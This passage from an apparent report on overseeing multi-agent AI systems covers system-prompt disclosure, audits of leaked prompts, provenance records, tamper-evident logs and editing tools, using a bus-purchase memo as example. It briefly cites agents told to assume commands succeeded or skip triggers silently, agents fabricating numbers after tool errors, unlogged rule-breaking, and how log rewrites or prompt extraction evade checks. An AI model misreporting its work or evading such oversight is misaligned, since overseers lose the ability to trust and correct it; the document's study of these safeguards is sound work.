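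Participants were more cautious about control. While 79% wanted some influence over system prompts, only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. More people wanted to set preferences (20%), pick from ready-made options (15%) or let the prompt adapt automatically (14%). One participant did not want "to act as a developer for the AI" for fear of making its answers worse. The survey covered what kind of control people wanted and when, but not over which topics, so it can't show whether they would rather change a safety rule or a tone of voice.

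The study also can't show that disclosure improves oversight. Participants reported what they would like, but it didn't test whether they could find the flaw in an answer when shown its prompt. Their most common reason for wanting transparency was to feel confident that the system was open about how it works. A published prompt could give people that feeling even if they never read it.

### Grading the prompts of 88 products

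*AISPA* (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance) is an attempt to judge whether system prompts serve a product's users. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took the prompts of 88 commercial products from six GitHub repositories of leaked or published prompts. The products included 37 general chatbots, 25 coding assistants and 9 autonomous agents.

A leaked prompt may be out of date, or a model may have made it up. Repository maintainers told the researchers that they extract a prompt several times, in separate chats, to check that the result stays the same. The researchers also compared copies across repositories. They found a second copy for 50 of the 88 products, and for the other 38 the only assurance is the maintainers' own checks. Only 22 of the 50 pairs overlapped by more than 70%. Some copies came from different dates, and some included more of the surrounding text. For example,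 the researchers' copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters, while another copy that included the full tool definitions had 237,000.

The grading took three rounds. First, Claude Opus 4.6 picked out passages relevant to eight topics: honesty about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, freedom from manipulation, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. It proposed a label for each passage, either protective of users or problematic. Six trained people then checked the proposals and could add passages the model had missed. Finally, three experts decided the final labels, using "problematic" only when all three agreed.

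Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (24%) had protective instructions under all eight headings. In 34 products (39%), at least one instruction worked against users' interests. Such instructions were a small share of the total, with 74 problematic labels against 2,346 protective ones. (The paper's abstract speaks of 3,249 instructions, while its results section reports 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages.)

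Some of the problematic instructions would directly hinder a person trying to supervise an agent. One told the model to assume a command had succeeded when the expected output did not appear. Another told it to skip any trigger that made no sense and not to inform the user. The most common problems, found in 18% of products, concerned users' freedom to decide for themselves. Instructions to carry out planned actions without asking the user first recurred among coding assistants and autonomous agents.

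The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including an instruction never to suggest ending the conversation. That instruction could be friendly or manipulative, depending partly on who is talking to the chatbot.

The 39% figure comes from leaked prompts, which may differ from those that better-protected products still hide. Anthropic ranked first among the companies, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions and 0.1 problematic ones per product. But counting protective instructions favours long prompts, and one of Anthropic's own Claude models proposed the labels in the first round. Although people checked the results, the model may have recognised the wording of Anthropic's rules more readily than that of other companies.

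The method would probably have missed the error in the bus memo. Lin and colleagues excluded "core logic" (instructions that define what the product does) unless it included a clause about ethics or safety. An instruction to use $18,000 for electricity looks like an ordinary part of the analyst's job. The bus system could have received protective labels in every category and still produced a memo that misled the city.

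Reading the prompts is also getting harder. Between 2024 and late 2025, their average length grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, and the average number of protective instructions rose from 15 to 38. At the late 2025 length, a decision-maker would have to read about 20,000 words to get through the prompts of all four bus agents.

### The case for secrecy

Companies may keep prompts confidential to protect proprietary information, defend against prompt injection and preserve safety rules (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026, *Prompt Governance?*). A competitor who saw a prompt could copy in seconds what took months to refine. Someone who knows the exact wording of a safety rule can look for requests it doesn't cover.

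One reply is that secrecy does not work very well. Lin and colleagues assembled their 88 prompts without extracting any themselves. In July 2025 Willison asked ChatGPT for the prompt behind its study mode, tried several approaches and got the same text each time. Determined attackers can do the same, so secrecy mostly hides prompts from people who would never try to extract them, such as a city treasurer. Still, an official copy would save an attacker from having to check whether a leaked one was genuine and current.

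Outsiders can also test a prompt that has been published. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how often Claude models' own values biased their answers in a betting task about donations, with and without the system prompt that Anthropic publishes. The prompt reduced the bias by more than half for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but their written reasoning was no more open about the bias that remained. An outsider who tested these models only without the prompt would have overestimated how biased they were with it in this task. If the prompt had been secret, outsiders could not have made the comparison.

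One compromise is to show prompts only to people who will keep them confidential. Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would check for manipulation, conflicts of interest and missing safeguards, and the public would learn only whether the product passed. Similarly, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to including the system prompt in a report on the model.

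An audit of this kind could catch an instruction to pose as a human, which users are unlikely to discover on their own. But companies can change prompts within days, as xAI did in July 2025, so a certificate would need renewing after every significant edit. Auditors would have to test the product as well as read its prompt. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found contradictory claims about how reliably these prompts control a model. They warn that rules that cover only the prompt's text could create a "false sense of control".

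Much of the dispute is about public disclosure, which the city does not need. Its vendor could show the treasurer the analyst's instructions under a confidentiality agreement and withhold its safety rules. Knowing that the analyst assumes $18,000 per bus would not help anyone get around a safety rule, and an electricity price has little value as a trade secret.

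## How does a provenance record link an output to the deliberation behind it?

Even if the vendor shows the treasurer the analyst's prompt, nothing connects its several thousand words of instructions to the memo that reports a saving of $1.76 million. A provenance record connects them by storing which inputs, prompts, agents and steps each output came from.

### Traces, provenance records, citations and authenticity labels

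Vendors use words like "traceable" for several kinds of record, and a reader can learn different things from each.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | In the bus example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | What happened, and in what order? | The analyst called the model at 10:42 and returned a table at 10:43 |
| Provenance record | What did this output come from? | The saving came from a calculation that used the analyst's prompt |
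| Citation | Which source supports this claim? | A footnote links the price of a bus to a manufacturer's quote |
| Content-authenticity label | Who signed this file, and has anyone changed it since? | A signature on the memo names the vendor's software |

The best-known standard for authenticity labels comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Software that follows the standard attaches a signed record to each file, describing how the file was made and edited. A label on the bus memo could prove that the memo came from the vendor's system, but not that its electricity price was correct.

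Unlike a citation, a provenance record can show what influenced a conclusion without supporting it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on tracing what agents do, separates supporting evidence from mere influence. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Similarly, the $18,000 shaped the whole result, but no source backs it up. Someone checking the memo's citations would find at most that one was missing, while a provenance record could show where the number entered the process. Citations also reveal little about the process itself, because two very different runs can end with the same ones.

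Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. They built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some benchmarks.

### The W3C model

Most work on provenance records builds on a standard that is older than today's language models. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. It describes the history of anything, from a blog post to a car, with three building blocks:

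- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document, a dataset or a prompt.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. The cost calculation is an activity.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. In this standard, the word covers people and organisations as well as software, so the vendor is an agent too.

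Named relations connect them. Four are enough to describe the analyst's work:

- The calculation **used** the analyst's prompt.
- The cost table **was generated by** the calculation.
- The cost table **was derived from** the analyst's prompt.
- The calculation **was associated with** the analyst.

The definitions are stricter than the everyday words: an entity cannot have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. If the log shows that the analyst first opened the electric utility's price list after finishing the table, the list cannot have affected the table.

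Under W3C's provenance standard, an output derives from an input only if the input influenced it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. The standard does not specify how to establish influence. With a language model, software can easily record every text that went into a call, but finding out which of those texts affected the answer takes experiments. A system that automatically marks the output as derived from everything in the prompt has therefore only established that those texts were used.

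Because an entity has "fixed aspects", a prompt before and after an edit is two entities, just as W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities connected by the activity of driving. If the vendor corrects the electricity price in March, the record of a January run must still link to the January text. If it linked to the analyst's current prompt instead, the treasurer would find the right price in the prompt and the wrong one in the memo.

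### PROV-AGENT

The 2013 standard has no specific terms for a prompt or a call to a language model, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. The researchers, from Oak Ridge and Argonne National Laboratories in the United States, wanted to track AI agents that help run scientific experiments. Existing agent software often logged prompts and responses separately from the related data and calculations, which made it hard to trace the later effects of a bad answer.

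PROV-AGENT makes an AI agent a subtype of W3C's agent and adds two activities, the running of a tool and the call to a model. A recorded decision then has the following structure:

1. The agent runs a tool, which uses data from earlier steps.
2. The tool calls a model. The call uses a prompt and a particular model, stored with its name, provider and settings.
3. The call generates a response, which the record attributes to the agent.
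4. A link shows that the call informed the tool's work.
5. The tool generates a decision, which later steps can use.

The provenance record treats the prompt, the response and the decision as separate entities. This helps when a model answers correctly but the surrounding software misreads the answer, as could happen with STORM's yes-or-no check on topics.

To capture all this, a programmer adds one line above each tool's code, and the software records what goes into the tool and what comes out. A separate wrapper around the model saves each prompt and response along with the model's details. Both send their records to a shared database while the agents are working. Because the agents don't have to describe their own work, a model's inaccurate account of what it did cannot distort this part of the record. The first version stored only an agent's name and identifier, although the design also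 allows for storing the versions of its tools and configuration.

The researchers tried the system on metal 3D printing. Sensors measure each printed layer, and a physics model on a supercomputer predicts how different settings would affect the next layers. Another program scores the options, and an agent that uses GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice feeds into the next, so an early mistake can spread through thousands of layers. The work is split between computers near the printer (the "edge"), a supercomputer centre and a model in the cloud, so the records are normally scattered across several places.

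With everything in one database, the researchers could answer five kinds of question:

- Which steps and data led to this decision, back to the first sensor reading?
- What did the agent decide at layer 2, which options did it have, and what reasoning did it give?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision influence later steps?
- Where did faulty data come from, and what else did it affect?

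Users can also type such questions into a chat window, though this puts another language model between the user and the record.

The evaluation was a preliminary demonstration. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one. They showed that one record can span all three kinds of computer and answer these questions, but they did not measure how much recording slowed the work or whether anyone found errors faster with it.

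The questions about surprising decisions and faulty data also start from an error someone has already noticed. The treasurer could use the same kind of query to check the $1.76 million, but would have no reason to unless the number looked suspicious.

### The record of the bus memo

The city's four agents produce the memo in six steps. Each step also uses the prompt of the agent that carries it out.

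| Step | Agent | Result | Earlier steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliability research | Researcher | Breakdown and repair figures | None |
| 2. Purchase-price research | Researcher | Electric fleet costs $4 million more | None |
| 3. Cost calculation | Analyst | Net saving of $1.76 million | 2 |
| 4. Challenge | Critic | Doubts that the buses will last 12 years | 3 |
| 5. Reply | Analyst | Defends the 12 years and repeats the total | 4 |
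| 6. Memo | Writer | Recommends electric buses | 1 and 5 |

The treasurer starts at the memo and asks where the $1.76 million came from. The writer took it from the analyst's reply, which repeats a total that the critic had quoted from the cost calculation. The calculation's two inputs are the purchase-price research, which accounts for the $4 million, and the analyst's prompt, which includes the line telling the analyst to use $18,000 per bus a year for electricity. The treasurer can't trace the $18,000 any further because that line has no source.

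The treasurer didn't have to read the reliability research, because it has no bearing on the total. This saves little time when the record has six steps, but a lot when it has several hundred.

The path also shows what the agents debated. The critic challenged the figure for how long the buses last, and the analyst answered. A memo could truthfully mention this exchange as a challenge to the calculation, without giving its subject, and many readers would find that reassuring. But nobody questioned the electricity price, and the table has no step for researching it. A record lists only the steps that happened, so the treasurer has to notice that this one is missing.

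Even a perfect record of this kind identifies only the whole prompt, so the treasurer must still find one line in several thousand words. The system could make this easier by recording each assumption as a separate entity, for example "electricity, $18,000 per bus a year, no source".

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests whether such labels survive as agents pass a claim along. Each claim travels with its source, a note on whether evidence supports it, and a list of the steps it has been through. At every stage, five checks establish whether the agent passed this information on correctly. The share of claims that pass is the "provenance preservation rate":

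$$r_i = \frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of claims checked at stage $i$, and $k_i$ is the number that passed all five checks.

The rate is per stage, and the bus total passes through three more stages after the calculation. If 90% of claims pass each stage, the share that passes all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on whether the same claims fail each time.

The researchers also compare the wording of each claim with the original. Suppose the analyst wrote, "Electricity costs $18,000 per bus a year, and nobody has confirmed this with the utility." If the writer kept the figure but dropped the warning that it was unconfirmed, the method would class the claim as "contracted", because the original implies the new version but not the other way round.

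### What a usable record contains

To reconstruct the memo, the city would need the record to hold the following:

- **The exact prompts and model versions.** This includes tasks that an orchestrator wrote during the run. A model's name may not be enough, since a request for "gpt-4" may reach a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613".
- **The documents the agents retrieved.** Web pages change, so a link may later lead to different text. The record should contain a copy.
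- **The results of tools.** An agent may try to look up a price, get an error message and fill in a plausible number. The final text looks the same as if the search had worked.
- **The messages between agents.** Without the critic's actual words, the treasurer would know only that there had been a challenge.
- **Discarded drafts.** An early version of the memo might have called the electricity price an assumption before the writer cut the sentence for length.
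- **Human edits and their authors.** The record should keep the text before and after each edit, with the time and the person's account.

A provenance record needs more detail about choices than about other steps. Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that the order of tasks does not show why the system chose one task over the alternatives. For each choice, the record must at least identify the model version, its input, the rule or threshold that settled the choice, and the result. If an orchestrator considered researching electricity prices and decided against it, the treasurer would find that decision in this part of the record.

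*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a record for use in disputes over what an agent did. The record stores the action a model proposed separately from the command that ran and its effect. It also stores any automatic policy check, any human approval, the material the agent had retrieved, the software versions, and which agent delegated the task. The researchers deliberately left out the models' written reasoning, partly because its form varies between providers and some may forbid customers to log it. The city might still want this reasoning, although a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

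Storing these details in labelled fields makes them much easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for the relevant entries. In one case, a text search for automatic safety checks returned 79 matches, including one relevant entry, while a search of the labelled field returned just that entry. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared their design with plain text logs, so a commercial logging product might have done better.

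A record can also show where it is incomplete. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that lists the kinds of evidence an operation should have left and flags any that are missing. A field marked "missing" would warn the treasurer that a tool result had been lost.

### Detecting changes and missing entries

If the bus purchase goes wrong, the vendor may have a reason to alter the record. Software can detect such changes using a hash, a short string of characters computed from a text. Changing one character produces a completely different hash.

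*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log in which every entry contains the hash of the entry before it and its own hash, which the software computes from the entry's content and the previous hash. If someone changes the $18,000 in the calculation's entry to $22,000, the entry no longer matches its hash. If they replace the hash too, it no longer matches the copy in the critic's entry. A program that checks the chain from the beginning reports the first mismatch.

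A person who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, notes that only a copy of the latest hash, kept elsewhere, would expose such a rewrite. The vendor could print that hash on the memo it sends to the city.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these defences by editing, deleting or reordering entries at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 entries. A simple chain of hashes exposed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Sealing the entries in batches exposed these changes too. The researchers also created a complete alternative version of the log's later history, which was exposed only by comparison with a hash published elsewhere.

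The researchers published theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries. A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to keep a neutral copy. For an organisation's internal audits, they consider a chain of hashes on write-once storage sufficient. Such storage is "append-only", meaning software can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones.

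None of these methods can recover an entry that nobody made. Suppose the critic had also questioned the electricity price and the software failed to log the message. The six remaining entries would still form a perfect chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple proof of this limit. In one history, an agent follows the rules throughout. In another, it does the same things but also breaks the rules once without logging it. The agent's log is identical in both, so no method that relies on this log alone can tell them apart, however securely the log is signed.

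An auditor therefore needs a second record that the agent and its operator do not control. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent's log shows three e-mails and passes every check, while the company's mail server shows four. They also report an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

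Producing the city's memo involves sending no e-mails, but the company that hosts the model may keep its own count of calls for billing. If it billed for seven calls and the record contains six, the record is missing a call, though the bill would not show what that call contained.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against reading too much into recorded approvals. An entry recording that a person confirmed an action shows that someone clicked a button while signed in to that person's account, but not what they understood.

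### What logging software records today

Much of this depends on what ordinary logging software collects. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names and formats for software logs so that one company's tools can read another company's logs. Its unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. The project is now extending these names and formats to generative AI.

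OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for nearly everything the city would need, but leaves the most important ones off unless a developer turns them on:

| Normally recorded | Recorded only if switched on |
|---|---|
| Type of operation and model provider | System prompt |
| Model requested and model that answered | Messages sent to the model and its replies |
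| Number of tokens in and out | Descriptions of the available tools |
| Name of each tool used | What the agent sent to a tool and what came back |

With the default settings, the log would show that the analyst called a model, which model answered and how many tokens it used, but not the $18,000. Such a log might still count as a record of "events" under the EU's AI Act.

OpenTelemetry's reasons for this choice are the cost of storing large texts, privacy rules, and the need to give different people access to technical data and to user data. For systems in regular use where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the texts separately, with their own access controls, and putting only a reference in the log.

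The standard is also unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the software vendor TrueFoundry, the project moved its rules for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to these rules in each of five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. A program that searches old logs for the new name would find nothing. The city will run its buses for 12 years, so its record should state which version of the rules it follows.

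Commercial products can capture more than the standard's default. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe LangSmith, Langfuse and Braintrust as recording prompts, tool use and the order of operations. Developers use them to debug their own systems. They are designed on the assumption that the company running the agents does not want to mislead anyone, so they do not commit the log to an outside party who could expose a later change.

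Products also differ in how much data conversion they require. Honeycomb, another logging product, can display an agent's operations on a timeline if the data follows OpenTelemetry's naming rules. Anthropic's Claude Code sends many standard fields, such as the model requested and the name of each tool, but users may have to convert other data themselves.

A detailed log may still not show which earlier results each step used, and a provenance record needs those links to be useful. Spans usually show which operation started another. If an orchestrator started all six steps of the bus memo, each step would appear as a branch of the orchestrator's work, and the log wouldn't show that the writer used the reliability research. A developer would have to record that link separately or infer it by comparing texts.

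### Storage and privacy

Hashes and labels take up little space. The simulated entries in Bindschaedler and colleagues' work took 512 bytes each, or about 51 megabytes for 100,000, but they did not contain full prompts.

Full prompts take more space because agents send the same text repeatedly. Suppose an agent with a system prompt of 30,000 characters makes 50 calls to a model, and each call adds 4,000 characters to the history sent with the next one. Saving the complete input of every call would take 6.4 million characters, while saving each text once and referring to it afterwards would take about 230,000. Either amount is trivial for a city that commissions a few dozen memos a year, but the difference would matter to a company with millions of runs a day.

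Privacy is a harder problem, because the texts that explain an output may include personal data. For a shortlist of bus drivers, the record would contain the applicants' CVs. An applicant may have a right to get this data deleted, but deleting an entry would break the chain of hashes.

One solution is to keep the texts outside the chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* computes its chain from hashes of the texts and stores the texts separately, in encrypted form, so it can erase an old text, mark the entry as redacted and log the erasure without invalidating the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every entry with a different key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can read only those three. They do not claim that destroying keys satisfies European privacy law. Whether it does may depend on the country and on what the remaining data reveals.

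Erasure also weakens oversight. If the vendor erased the analyst's prompt after six months, the record would still prove that the analyst made a calculation, but it would no longer show that the calculation used $18,000.

### Why a record may not reproduce a run

Even with a complete record, the same agents might not write the same memo again. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. Developers can sometimes set a "seed", a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry says only that this makes the same result more likely. Alnasir adds that results can depend on the model's weights, how it splits text into tokens, and small numerical differences between computers.

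The city controls few of these. A vendor that uses another company's model cannot save the model's weights, and companies regularly withdraw old models. The same web search will return different pages in 2030 than in 2026. Anyone who needs to repeat a run exactly would have to use a downloadable model and keep copies of it, the software and all the documents.

The treasurer doesn't need an exact repeat to check the bus memo. The record preserves the purchase prices, the $18,000 and the formula, so anyone can redo the calculation with a calculator, or enter the utility's real price to see how the saving changes. The treasurer would still have to find out whether the writer would have recommended the buses at that price.

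## What can a person edit, and what happens after an edit?

To find out whether the writer would still recommend the buses at a different electricity price, the treasurer has to change the $18,000 and have the agents work with the new figure. She could make the change in several places, and an edit in some of them would affect more than this memo.

| What the person edits | In the bus example | What the edit affects |
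|---|---|---|
| An agent's standing prompt | Replace the $18,000 in the analyst's prompt | Every later run that uses the prompt |
| The plan | Add a step that looks up the local electricity price | The steps that have yet to run |
| A message between agents | Ask the critic to challenge the electricity price | This run, from that message onwards |
| An intermediate result | Correct the total in the cost table | The steps of this run that use the table |

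Correcting the total would fix this memo, but the next one would start from $18,000 again. Correcting the standing prompt would fix both, unless the vendor uses the same analyst for another city with cheaper electricity.

### Standing prompts

With several agents, it can be hard to know whose standing prompt to change. Kawamura, Waki and Tateno (2026), in *PROTEA*, describe a tool from Sony that helps developers find the right agent and revise its prompt:

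1. The developer loads the agents and a set of test questions.
2. The developer checks each agent's prompt and the criteria for judging its output.
3. The agents answer the test questions.
4. A language model scores every agent's output from 0 to 1.
5. The developer opens an agent with a low score and sees the reason for it, along with the current prompt and a suggested revision.
6. The developer accepts, rewrites or rejects the suggestion. After a change, PROTEA runs all the agents again and shows how the outputs and scores differ.

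Developers often know the correct final answer to a test question but not what each agent should have contributed. PROTEA therefore uses a model to work backwards from the correct answer and draft the output that each agent would have needed to pass on.

Sony tried PROTEA on two of its own systems. One checks documents against company rules, and its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 83.9%. The other recommends items, and the share of cases with a suitable item in the top five rose from 30% to 38%. People wrote and approved the new prompts in both cases. Since no comparison group revised the prompts without PROTEA, the improvement may have come more from the developers' attention than from the tool.

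PROTEA would be of limited use to the city because it has no earlier bus purchase with a known correct answer. If the vendor had tested its agents on a city that did pay $18,000, the analyst would have passed the test.

XAgen (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is for people with less technical experience. It turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools that light up as the work proceeds. Users can click on a step to read its prompt and output, add a comment, edit the prompt and start another run. A language model judges each output against the task's goals and the users' comments.

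Eight people from the researchers' organisation each tried to improve two faulty systems, one that designed web pages and one that wrote literature reviews. They used XAgen for one system, and raw logs and a commercial monitoring product for the other. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked its flowchart best. They rated the comment feature lowest, partly because the 20-minute sessions left little time to use it. The study did not measure whether people fixed more errors with XAgen or fixed them faster.

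Some participants pasted the judge's wording straight into a prompt, and one thought its feedback was sometimes more thorough than their own. Pasting saves effort, but if the judge is wrong, its mistake becomes an instruction that a person appears to have approved.

### Messages and intermediate results

AGDebugger, from Microsoft Research, lets a person rewind a run and change what one agent told another. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describe how it works:

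1. Before the agents process a message, AGDebugger saves each agent's state, such as the web page it has open.
2. The user chooses an earlier message and rewrites it.
3. AGDebugger returns the agents to the state they were in before that message.
4. The agents receive the new version and continue from there.
5. AGDebugger keeps the old run as a separate branch for comparison.

Agents also report their results in messages, so the same steps let a user replace an intermediate result.

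The rewind is only approximate. A browser can return to the same page, but the website may have changed since. If an agent has sent an e-mail, AGDebugger can't unsend it. The bus agents only research and write, so the treasurer could rewind them safely.

Fourteen people with experience with language models tested AGDebugger on two web research questions that a team of five agents kept getting wrong. One question was how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks had in 1977. The failed runs were 71 and 90 messages long.

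Six of the participants looked for the errors and spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. They described the errors equally well with the full version and a simpler one that could not rewind, although five of the six preferred the full version.

The other eight participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer. They made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions, such as sorting a table before reading the first row. Two of the eight succeeded, but the group rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, and participants said it helped them understand what the agents were doing. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how often people can repair a run, though the researchers had deliberately picked questions that the agents consistently failed.

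AGDebugger also let participants edit the agents' standing prompts, but nobody did. They seemed worried about breaking agents whose inner workings they didn't know. A city treasurer would probably be at least as cautious.

### Plans

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two other research systems, Magentic-UI and Cocoa, that let people add, edit and remove steps in a plan that runs as a simple list. The paper's own prototype, AMBIPOM, draws the plan as a diagram, with arrows showing which steps need the results of others. The treasurer could use it to add a search for the local electricity price and connect it to the cost calculation.

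A language model called the planner drafts the plan, and agents for code, mathematics, web search and everyday reasoning carry it out. To change the plan, the user makes three choices:

- **Direct edit or written feedback.** The user changes the diagram by hand or tells the planner what to change.
- **Whole plan or selected part.** Written feedback can apply to everything or only to the steps the user has selected.
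- **Small or compound change.** A small change might add or delete one step. A compound change merges several steps or splits one.

The update rule depends mainly on the first two choices. Here $P$ is the current plan, $S$ is the selected part, $P \setminus S$ is everything else, and $P'$ is the new plan:

$$P' = \begin{cases} \text{apply}(P, \text{edits}) & \text{for direct edits} \\ \text{planner}(P, \text{feedback}) & \text{for feedback on the whole plan} \\ \text{planner}(S, \text{feedback}) \oplus (P \setminus S) & \text{for feedback on a selected part} \end{cases}$$

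The symbol $\oplus$ means that software fits the rewritten part back into the rest of the plan.

Ordinary software applies direct edits exactly as the user entered them, while a language model interprets written feedback. If the user selects only some steps, the planner receives just those steps and their inputs and outputs. This prevents it from damaging the other steps, but also leaves it without information about their purpose. Users can merge or split steps by hand or let the model propose the new steps.

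He and colleagues tested AMBIPOM with 13 volunteers from one industrial research lab, all of whom used language models at least daily. Each participant answered eight questions, such as how many chapters a *Harry Potter* book has on average, and each question came with a plan that could contain errors. Participants used the full version for four questions and a basic version for the other four, which allowed only small direct edits and feedback on the whole plan.

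| Average result | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps in the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per question | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Rounds of editing and running | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Individual operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of direct edits (lower is easier) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Direct edits did what the user intended, out of 7 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

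The extra features made editing feel easier but did not lead to better answers. The versions differed by only four correct answers out of 52 attempts each, which could easily be chance. The researchers did not rely on significance tests for such a small group.

Participants found direct edits predictable but laborious. Written feedback on the whole plan was easy but risky, and one participant compared it to "rolling a dice" and worried that the planner would ruin the plan. In the ratings for the basic version, written feedback likewise took less effort than direct edits (4.0 vs. 4.4) but matched participants' intentions less well (5.6 vs. 6.4).

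Five of the 13 participants liked automatic merging and splitting best, and four preferred each kind of written feedback. Nobody liked manual editing best, but people used it to repair details after the planner made a larger change. Ten participants inspected the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early to see what failed. Participants wrote 178 messages to the planner. In 169 of them they told it exactly what to do, and in the other nine they described a problem for it to solve.

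The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, and participants checked less carefully as they grew tired. Many inspected intermediate results early on but later tended to accept results that looked plausible.

A separate test of the planner suggests that the fear of a ruined plan was somewhat exaggerated. The researchers created 1,150 broken plans by introducing faults into good ones, then gave the planner written instructions for each repair. When the feedback was on the whole plan, the planner left 97% to 100% of the unrelated steps unchanged, depending on the type of fault. For the arithmetic questions, plans repaired this way produced the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 55% for plans repaired after feedback on a selected part.

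When a step's description was wrong, selecting only part of the plan gave correct results 90% of the time, compared with 86% for the whole plan. When a step was missing, it gave correct results only 13% of the time, compared with 86% for the whole plan. The treasurer could therefore correct the $18,000 by selecting just that part, but would do better to show the planner the whole plan when asking for the missing price search. However, the instructions in this test named the exact repair, which a treasurer with only a vague suspicion could not do.

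### Does helping with the plan make people better judges of it?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether working on a plan helps people know when to trust the result. The study involved 248 people and six everyday tasks, including simulated flight bookings and credit card payments. An agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much participants took part in each stage.

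Involvement helped people fix flawed plans and mistakes in carrying them out. But it did not bring their trust into line with whether the outcome was correct. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. Involvement also required mental effort, made participants less confident in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plan worse.

The bus plan would also look plausible, because its steps are in a sensible order: research reliability and prices, calculate the costs, invite objections and write a memo. A treasurer who had helped arrange those steps might feel they had checked the memo, even though the $18,000 was in a prompt and not in the plan.

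### Repeating only the affected steps

Suppose the treasurer estimates that electricity will cost $24,000 per bus a year and enters this figure in the analyst's prompt. The calculation becomes:

- Energy saving per bus and year: $30,000 − $24,000 = $6,000
- Energy saving for the fleet: $6,000 × 40 buses × 12 years = $2.88 million
- Net result: $2.88 million − $4 million = −$1.12 million

The saving of $1.76 million has become a loss of $1.12 million, and the memo has to change with it.

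The simplest solution is to run everything again, as PROTEA does. This can be slow. One of the 12 practitioners interviewed for XAgen sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix. Rerunning everything also makes the two memos harder to compare, because the researcher might return different reliability figures the second time, and the treasurer would not know which changes in the memo came from the new electricity price.

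Selective re-running avoids this. The software uses the links in the provenance record to find every step that depends on the edited text, directly or through other steps. It repeats those steps and keeps the other results. For the bus memo, it repeats four of the six:

| Step | Repeat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliability research | No | Does not use the analyst's prompt |
| 2. Purchase-price research | No | Does not use the analyst's prompt |
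| 3. Cost calculation | Yes | Uses the edited prompt |
| 4. Challenge | Yes | Uses the new total |
| 5. Reply | Yes | Answers the new challenge |
| 6. Memo | Yes | Uses the new reply and the stored reliability research |

Repeating the calculation and replacing the total in the memo is not enough, because the old challenge was about whether the buses would last 12 years. At $18,000, the extra purchase cost paid for itself after about 8 years, so arguing that the buses would last 12 years also supported the purchase. At $24,000 it takes almost 17 years, so the purchase would not pay for itself even if the buses lasted 12.

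Following every link can also repeat work unnecessarily. Suppose the memo recommended electric buses both because they saved money and because a state law required them. The new price would remove the first reason, but the law could still support the recommendation. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes a prototype that accounts for such cases. It stores evidence, assumptions, constraints, objections and decisions as separate items in a dependency graph, and records each set of reasons sufficient to support a claim.

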